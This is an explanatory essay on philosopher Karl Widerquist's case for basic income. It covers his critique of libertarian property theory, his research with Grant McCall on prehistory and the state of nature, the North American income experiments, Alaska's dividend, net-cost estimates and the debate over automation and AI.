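Widerquist denies that anyone can neatly separate the value of resources from the value of labor. He argues that the government decides on what terms people may own things, so it can set the price, much as a monopoly seller can. He uses a similar idea in *A Dilemma for Libertarianism* against libertarians who think taxation is theft.

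Natural-rights libertarians such as Robert Nozick judge property by its history. They consider a holding just if someone first appropriated it fairly and it then changed hands voluntarily, with compensation for any thefts. Widerquist adds that they need a statute of limitations, because almost no title has a clean record going back to the first owner. If a distribution of property meets these conditions, libertarians accept it, however unequal it is.

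He then imagines a Britain that begins with private landowners and no government. The estates grow through trade, marriage and inheritance until one woman owns the whole island. She starts calling herself Queen, her tenants subjects and her rents taxes. She has broken no libertarian rule, so she may tax and regulate as she pleases. If she leaves the estate to Parliament, Parliament may do the same.

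One objection is that real governments got their powers by force, but according to Widerquist, so did real landowners. William I conquered England and handed out the titles from which modern English ones descend. If enough time has passed to make those titles legitimate, the government's power to tax them is legitimate too. People who bought land since then bought it subject to tax, at a price that presumably reflected this, so abolishing the tax would give them something they never paid for.

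Widerquist concedes that libertarians have a better case in the United States, where the income tax needed a constitutional amendment and there was no minimum wage until the 1930s. But owners who rely on nineteenth-century titles face the problem that the country took most of its territory from native peoples in that century.

Rodgers (2009), in *Why There Are No Dilemmas in Widerquist's "A Dilemma for Libertarians"*, answers that libertarians never claimed that only a minimal state could be just. Nozick allowed people to agree to a more extensive one. The minimal state is the most that a government may impose on people who haven't consented. Rodgers compares this to a "No Swimming" sign on a private pond, which doesn't stop the owner from inviting friends in. On this view, the Queen's rule is acceptable if her tenants consented and were free to leave, but the Czar's was not, because he murdered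 his subjects and kept them from emigrating.

Rodgers concedes that a just government could own everything, which is most of what Widerquist set out to show. The consent Rodgers asks for would also come from people who need the Queen's land to live. If that consent is good enough, taxpayers who stay in Britain and buy houses there have arguably given it too.

Rodgers is more persuasive on history. He notes that Murray Rothbard, another libertarian, would leave land of uncertain origin with its current holders only if they aren't criminals. That condition could distinguish a family that innocently bought a farm from a government that conquered the country and still rules it. Widerquist would need to explain why a state can keep its claim to land despite its own crimes. Rodgers says he hasn't proved the libertarian version of history, only that libertarians have offered evidence for it.

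An admiring essay from the anarchist Center for a Stateless Society (C4SS) retells the argument with a King Larry who owns the Hawaiian island of Lanai, and adds that he could stop his subjects from leaving by refusing to sell them wood for a boat.

Widerquist uses the Queen as a reduction to absurdity, to show that something is wrong with any theory that permits her. Yet his own theory makes the state the ultimate landlord, with the power to set the price of ownership. Unlike the Queen, this state must leave everyone enough to live independently and must seek wide agreement to its terms. The basic income is therefore essential to his account of legitimate taxation, because a state that taxed property and left some people destitute would be uncomfortably like the Queen's.

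### Testing the state of nature

Libertarians have one principle that might restrain the Queen, the Lockean proviso, which requires that private ownership leave nobody worse off. Nozick wrote that he believed a free market would satisfy it, and mentioned a few of the market's benefits. Widerquist wanted to know whether Nozick was right. In the preface to *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017), he dates the project to about 2007, just after he finished the article on libertarianism. His co-author, the anthropologist Grant S. McCall, started at about the same time, but neither knew of the other until 2010.

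Widerquist and McCall test what they call the Hobbesian hypothesis, the claim that everyone is better off under a state with private property than they would be without either. Thomas Hobbes used a version of it in 1651 to justify the state, and Locke's proviso brought much the same claim into the defense of property. Widerquist and McCall trace it through later political thought and find that few of the philosophers who repeat it offer any evidence. Early writers relied on the colonial prejudice that any "civilized" man must be better off than any "savage". Later ones treated the claim as obvious because they had heard it so often.

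In *The State of Nature, Prehistory, and Mythmaking* (2022), Widerquist and McCall respond to the possible objection that the state of nature is only an illustration. They argue that this excuses theorists from providing evidence without explaining how a purely illustrative story could support their conclusions. If a theorist justifies the state to each person by saying that each person benefits from it, someone has to check whether each person does.

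The hypothesis is about everyone, so high average incomes can't establish it. Widerquist and McCall use anthropological and archaeological research to compare the least advantaged people in modern states with people in small-scale stateless societies. They examine violence, then broader welfare, including health, lifespan and freedom. They accept that stateless societies tend to be more violent than present-day states, but find that some keep violence low enough to make life there quite unlike Hobbes's war of all against all. They conclude that the worst-off people in state societies are worse off than people who still live outside the control of states and property law.

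Hunter-gatherer societies do better on some of these measures than on others. Many of their children die young, so they compare much worse on lifespan when it is measured from birth than when it is measured from adulthood. There is also no agreed way to weigh a forager's independence against a poor city-dweller's access to a hospital. But the two authors need to show only that some people in state societies do worse, whereas a defender of the hypothesis has to show that nobody does.

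They conclude that states must treat disadvantaged people much better before either justification can succeed, not that people should go back to foraging. Basic income is one way to do that, and according to BIEN's profile, the book mentions it only once, on the last page.

In *The Prehistory of Private Property* (2021), Widerquist and McCall apply the same test to three more beliefs: that inequality is natural or inevitable, that capitalism interferes with people less than any other system does, and that private property arises naturally when individuals claim unused land and trade it. They challenge the first belief by describing how small-scale societies keep their members politically, socially and economically equal. They challenge the second by comparing the market economy with that of hunter-gatherer bands, where people can use the land without an owner's permission. The comparison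 is effective against libertarians, who define freedom as the absence of interference, but it would matter less to someone who measures freedom by the range of things a person can do.

They find that societies with common property were once nearly everywhere, and that states imposed private property through a long series of violent seizures. Widerquist had used some similar evidence in 2009. In the earliest farming communities, property rights were complex and overlapping, and no group of owners could shut everyone else out. The first individual landowners were typically chiefs. In Hawaii, for example, chiefs allocated plots to farmers and controlled their labor through the irrigation systems. If that is the usual pattern, the first landlords were also the first governments, and the story of the Queen is closer to history than that of the independent homesteader.

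A defender of markets can accept all of this and still argue that only private property and prices can organize work among billions of strangers. Foraging bands could never support the present population. In his thesis, Widerquist grants that this efficiency argument is partly true but sets it aside, arguing that it can't justify extreme inequality and destitution without appealing to some other value. His reply seems right but incomplete. An efficient system doesn't need to leave anyone destitute, but how large an income it could guarantee is an economic question that can't be settled with evidence from prehistory.

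Some of the praise for these books comes from campaigners for basic income. The publisher's page for Widerquist's 2013 book quotes a review from *Citizen's Income*, the publication of a British campaign group called the Citizen's Income Trust, which calls the book "an important contribution to the literature on universal benefits". The Trust also reviewed *Prehistoric Myths* and observed that the book "has an agenda". A 2019 review of *Prehistoric Myths* in *Verbo*, a Spanish journal with no such connection, calls it interesting and introduces Widerquist as a public defender of basic income against capitalism and libertarian ideology.

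Widerquist and McCall have also debated their findings with other scholars of prehistory. In 2024 they had an exchange in *Contemporary Political Theory* with David Wengrow, who co-wrote *The Dawn of Everything*, a widely read book on early societies. Widerquist's CV lists another joint paper, "An Important Point and a Misidentified Target", as forthcoming in 2026. Judging by its title, the paper may be a reply to a critic, but the CV names neither a critic nor a journal.

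## Evidence, cost and automation

### The income experiments

From 1968 into the early 1980s, the American and Canadian governments ran five experiments offering thousands of families a negative income tax. In *A failure to communicate* (2005), Widerquist reviewed the findings and how the press and politicians had interpreted them.

The first negative income tax experiment began in New Jersey and later spread to Pennsylvania. The others took place in rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; Seattle and Denver; and Manitoba, Canada. *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (Levine, Watts, Hollister and colleagues, 2005) explains that the main goal was to find out how much less people would work with a guaranteed income. *The negative income tax* (1981), an article in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review*, describes the design. Researchers drew a sample of low-income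 families, assigned some to receive payments and others to a control group, and compared how much the two groups worked. They also varied the size of the payment to see whether more generous plans had larger effects.

In the studies Widerquist reviewed, husbands who were offered payments worked 0.5 to 9 percent less than husbands in the control groups. Wives worked 0 to 27 percent less, and single mothers worked 15 to 30 percent less. The percentages for women are larger partly because women worked fewer paid hours to begin with.

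Widerquist thinks much of the press treated any fall in hours worked as proof that the idea had failed. But almost everyone expected some fall, since people with another source of income can afford to work a bit less. A 7 percent gap in hours between two groups also doesn't mean that 7 percent of workers quit. Some people took longer to find their next job. Researchers found no sign of a mass withdrawal from work.

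He seems right about that, but work may have fallen by more than the studies he relied on found. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, reanalyzed the data on two-parent families. They digitized paper records from Manitoba, which increased that sample by about 65 percent, and restored many New Jersey households that earlier researchers had excluded. In those two experiments, they estimate that the share of women working fell by 17 to 26 percent and women's hours by 32 to 36 percent. For men in Manitoba, Denver and Pennsylvania, they find falls of 6 to 10 percent.

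Campaigners often cite much smaller figures for Manitoba: 1 percent for men, 3 percent for married women and 5 percent for unmarried women. Riddell and Riddell report that nobody can replicate the data behind the only published study of work there. They also found that the Gary and Seattle experiments did not produce comparable groups, so those results are hard to trust in either direction.

But they found benefits too. Women in Manitoba's treatment group were happier and 27 percent more satisfied with how their household divided tasks. An earlier finding that the payments increased divorce came entirely from Seattle. In *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, Riddell and Riddell (2024) found that some single mothers in Denver and Manitoba worked more under a negative income tax, which had stronger work incentives than traditional welfare.

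The new estimates make it harder to call the work response small. They matter more for what a basic income would cost than for whether it would be a mistake, at least on Widerquist's theory, because a free person has to be able to turn down work and some people will.

### What trials can't settle

In *A Critical Analysis of Basic Income Experiments*, Widerquist (2018) argues that even a well-run trial can't answer the questions voters care about most. They want to know what a permanent, national basic income would do to the country and whether it would be worth having. A trial shows what happens when a small number of people get money for a few years.

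People who know the payments will stop have good reason to keep their jobs, so a short trial may understate how much less they would work under a permanent program. But a few hundred scattered families can't force employers to raise wages. If every worker could afford to refuse a bad job, employers might have to pay more, and the better pay would draw some people back to work. Trial participants also don't pay the taxes that a national program would need. These problems bias the results in different directions, so nobody can simply adjust a trial's result up or down to get the national one.

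A saturation study, which makes everyone in a town eligible, comes closer to measuring the effects on a whole community. Manitoba's experiment included one in the town of Dauphin. In the book, Widerquist calls it the only such study of a basic income guarantee in a richer country at the time of writing. The Canadian government canceled the project in 1980 before researchers had fully analyzed the data, and no one returned to it for decades.

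Voters also disagree about values. Two people can accept that wives worked 20 percent less and still disagree about whether that was bad, especially if the wives spent the time with their children. Widerquist wants researchers to start from the questions the public is asking and explain how far their findings help answer them. He doesn't think a list of caveats at the end of a report is enough.

Riddell and Riddell, who analyze trials, are more hopeful about them. They expect to learn much from recent pilots, and their work on Manitoba shows that even a canceled experiment can produce useful evidence on questions its designers mostly neglected. That doesn't resolve Widerquist's point about national effects, but it is a good reason to keep running trials.

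Widerquist doesn't always use the evidence himself. After a 2017 debate with him, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2017) that he had expected Widerquist to "run circles around me" on the research, but that Widerquist had mostly attacked the legitimacy of private property.

### The Alaska model

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a dividend every year since 1982, so it offers evidence on a scale no trial can match. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays out some of the returns in cash, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a person.

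Widerquist and Michael Howard edited two books on Alaska's dividend in 2012. *Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend* examines how it works and whether it is a suitable model, and *Exporting the Alaska Model* considers how other places could adapt it. Widerquist and Howard propose copying three connected policies: collect public revenue from natural resources, save it in a permanent fund, and pay everyone a share of the returns. A government without oil could charge for land, minerals or broadcasting frequencies instead.

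The Alaska model fits Widerquist's view that owners owe other people something for the resources they control. But the dividend is much too small to live on, and Alaska has no state income tax. The state's experience is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a full basic income and the taxes needed to fund it.

Widerquist wrote *Universal Basic Income* (2024), an introductory book, at the request of MIT Press. It has a chapter on the evidence about basic income's effects and a later one on Alaska. New Books Network describes the book as "neither academic nor polemic" but says it takes a position in favor of basic income.

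### What a basic income would cost

People usually estimate the cost of a basic income by multiplying the payment by the population. In *The Cost of Basic Income*, Widerquist (2017) calls the result the gross cost and argues that it is misleading. Suppose the government taxes Havemore $1 and gives it to Haveless. It then makes the program universal by taxing Havemore another dollar and giving it back to him. The gross cost has doubled to $2, but Havemore is no worse off. The net cost is still $1, the amount that moves from one person to another.

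He applied this idea to the United States in 2017 and again in 2026, with his Georgetown-Qatar colleague Jack Rossbach. The newer version gives each adult $16,000 a year and each child $8,000, slightly above the official poverty line for a person living alone. An imaginary 50 percent tax on all other income takes the money back. A household's net benefit is therefore its basic income minus half its other income. For an adult living alone, it works like this:

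| Other income | Basic income | Tax at 50% | Net benefit | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16,000 | $0 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| $16,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| $32,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 | $32,000 |

The adult breaks even at $32,000, where the model stops increasing the tax. Rossbach and Widerquist add up the net benefits of all households below their break-even points and get $783.7 billion for 2024, or 2.67 percent of GDP. The gross cost is $4.86 trillion, about six times as much.

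The 2017 estimate was $539 billion, or 2.95 percent of GDP, based on 2015 data and payments of $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child. The 2026 paper puts the cost for 2015 at 3.70 percent of GDP, about a quarter higher. Payment size doesn't explain the difference, because the 2026 paper's $16,000 in 2024 dollars was worth about $12,000 in 2015.

The difference comes from how the two papers treat households. In 2017 Widerquist only had averages for each income bracket, so he treated everyone in a bracket as one giant household. This made the cost look too low in two ways:

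- **Small households above their break-even point.** With the 2024 payment, a single adult who earns $40,000 gets $16,000 and would pay $20,000 at the full tax rate. The old method subtracted the extra $4,000 from the program's cost, although the tax was supposed to stop at the break-even point.
- **Large households with higher incomes.** A couple with two children and $90,000 of income gets $48,000 and pays $45,000 in tax, so they come out $3,000 ahead. The old method left them out because the average household in their bracket did not benefit.

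Using records of individual households fixes both problems. In the 2024 data, the first correction adds about $64 billion and the second about $113 billion.

The paper also finds that the cost has fallen from 9.35 percent of GDP in 1967. In inflation-adjusted dollars it hardly changed, rising from $756 billion to $784 billion, while GDP grew to more than three and a half times its earlier size. But the payment keeps the same purchasing power, so it shrinks relative to what other people earn. The cost of a basic income that kept up with average incomes would not have fallen in the same way.

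Many researchers also consider the official poverty line too low. Rossbach and Widerquist estimate that a payment 50 percent larger would cost $1.93 trillion, or 6.59 percent of GDP. The cost rises by almost 150 percent because everyone who already benefits gets more and many other households start to benefit.

### Work, taxes and what the model leaves out

The model assumes that people keep earning what they earn now. In the 2024 estimate, the households that would receive more than they pay have about $2.06 trillion of other income, half of which goes toward paying for their own basic incomes. If that income fell by 10 percent, the net cost would rise by about $103 billion, to 3 percent of GDP. This calculation leaves out lost revenue from existing taxes, the higher wages that Widerquist expects, and the people just above the break-even point who might also cut their hours.

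The 50 percent rate is a bigger problem because it comes on top of existing taxes. A couple with two children would break even at $96,000. Just below that point, income and payroll taxes would bring their combined rate to almost 70 percent, so they would keep only about $300 of a $1,000 raise. Rossbach and Widerquist reply that such families would still pay less tax overall, after counting the basic income. That is true, but the families would still have a reason to turn down extra work. Rossbach and Widerquist acknowledge that lowering the rate would raise the program's cost, and they leave the size of the increase to future research.

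The $783.7 billion estimate also doesn't include a plan for who would pay. Its hypothetical tax takes back the payments to people above the break-even point but raises nothing more from them, so a real government would need further taxes or spending cuts. The estimate also assumes that existing benefits are taxed, so someone who receives $20,000 from Social Security and other programs would end up with $26,000, not $36,000. The figure is still a useful measure of how much money would move between households.

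Cost was one of the main disputes in Widerquist's 2019 debate at Dartmouth with Oren Cass of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. According to the Rockefeller Center's report, Widerquist gave his figure of $539 billion in his opening remarks. The report links that figure to a $10,000 payment, but it is for his $12,000 plan. Cass then put the cost of paying every American $10,000 at more than $3 trillion a year. In his rebuttal, Widerquist told the audience to imagine taking a dollar out of their wallets and putting it back, and said a basic income changes neither people's total tax burden nor their marginal rates.

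Widerquist is right that $3 trillion greatly overstates the burden. But he is wrong about marginal rates, at least for his own plan, which adds 50 percentage points to the rate its beneficiaries face. Cass's complaint that the government would take much of every dollar, starting with the first one earned, therefore still holds when cost is measured as net rather than gross.

Some critics on the left also think the cost is high. Alex Gourevitch and Lucas Stanczyk put the gross cost of a poverty-line basic income at 26 percent of GDP and suggest a net cost of 10 to 13 percent. In *The Voluntary-Participation Ideal*, a draft chapter for *Universal Basic Income: A Janus Debate*, Widerquist objects that they reached the net figure without looking at data. He is writing the book with Stanczyk, and his April 2026 CV still listed it as under contract, with publication expected that year.

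### Automation and AI

Widerquist doesn't think the case for basic income should depend on a forecast of mass unemployment, though many people now support it because they expect machines to take most jobs. He was writing about technology and work well before the recent advances in AI. The work he lists on automation includes a 2006 essay on John Maynard Keynes's predictions about work and a 2014 review of *The Second Machine Age*, a book on digital technology and the economy.

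In "Why wait until the robots take our jobs?", a September 2024 article for openDemocracy, Widerquist argues that forecasts of robots taking jobs give people an excuse to put off basic income. He is more concerned with displacement, which happens even when the total number of jobs is growing. A 50-year-old coal miner whose mine closes may spend the rest of his career in badly paid work, and the prospect of his grandchildren doing better is little comfort. A basic income would give him time to retrain and, even if he never earned his old wage again, would help him refuse the worst jobs.

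He repeated the argument in April 2026, after Elon Musk called for a "universal high income" to deal with unemployment caused by AI. Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, replies that this is just a generous basic income under another name. He agrees that automation and AI make a larger payment affordable. But he thinks the main problems are low wages, inequality and insecurity, which have worsened for decades without a lasting rise in unemployment. He also rejects Musk's claim that AI will produce enough goods to prevent inflation, and expects the government will need to tax wealthier people to hold down their spending.

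Widerquist overstates how little most Americans have gained from growth. According to the 2026 cost paper, its basic income would have benefited about 129 million people in 1970, or 63 percent of the population, and 130 million in 2024, or 38 percent. The payment has the same purchasing power in both years, so a much smaller share of Americans now have incomes low enough to benefit. Smaller families and more women in paid work explain part of the decline. The decline is compatible with rising inequality, but it contradicts his claim that most people have shared little, if at all, in the gains.

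Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, doubts both the forecast of job losses from AI and basic income as the remedy. Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, argues that AI will change which jobs people do but that new industries will emerge. He points out that unemployment was only 4.3 percent, though he accepts that AI has already slowed entry-level hiring in some industries. He also cites American trials in which recipients worked less, with little evidence of lasting gains in mental health, and estimates that giving everyone $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year.

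That is also a gross figure, so Widerquist already has an answer to it. Bourne's doubts about mass unemployment don't weaken his case much either, because he shares some of them and thinks a basic income is already needed. They are a stronger objection to proposals such as the AI Dividend from Alex Bores, a New York legislator. As Bores describes it in Semafor, the payments would begin automatically when the economy met certain conditions.

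Cass's objection about a basic income's effect on work is harder for Widerquist to answer. At Dartmouth, Cass argued that people need to feel they are producing something useful for others, that work supports marriage and family life, and that working-class people tend to ask for jobs rather than checks. The Manitoba results give some reason to doubt that a guaranteed income would damage families, but they can't show what would happen if many people stopped working permanently.

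Widerquist answers in the draft chapter that society should attract people to work with luxuries instead of threatening them with poverty. He imagines castaways on an island who need a well. They could all dig it together, but a Mr. Howell offers to dig it alone in exchange for extra land. The others contribute by making do with less land, and everyone may prefer this to a rule that makes them all dig. The example shows why equal work isn't always the fairest arrangement, but not that enough people would volunteer for the work a whole country needs, or that those who didn't would be happier.

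Widerquist expects a basic income to raise wages because employers would have to make better offers to people who could refuse. This part of his argument would fail if AI replaced most workers, because employers would have no reason to improve their offers to people they didn't need. He could still argue that owners owe everyone else compensation for control of the world's resources, since that claim doesn't depend on demand for labor. But taxes on wages would raise much less, so most of the money for a basic income would have to come from the owners of land and capital.
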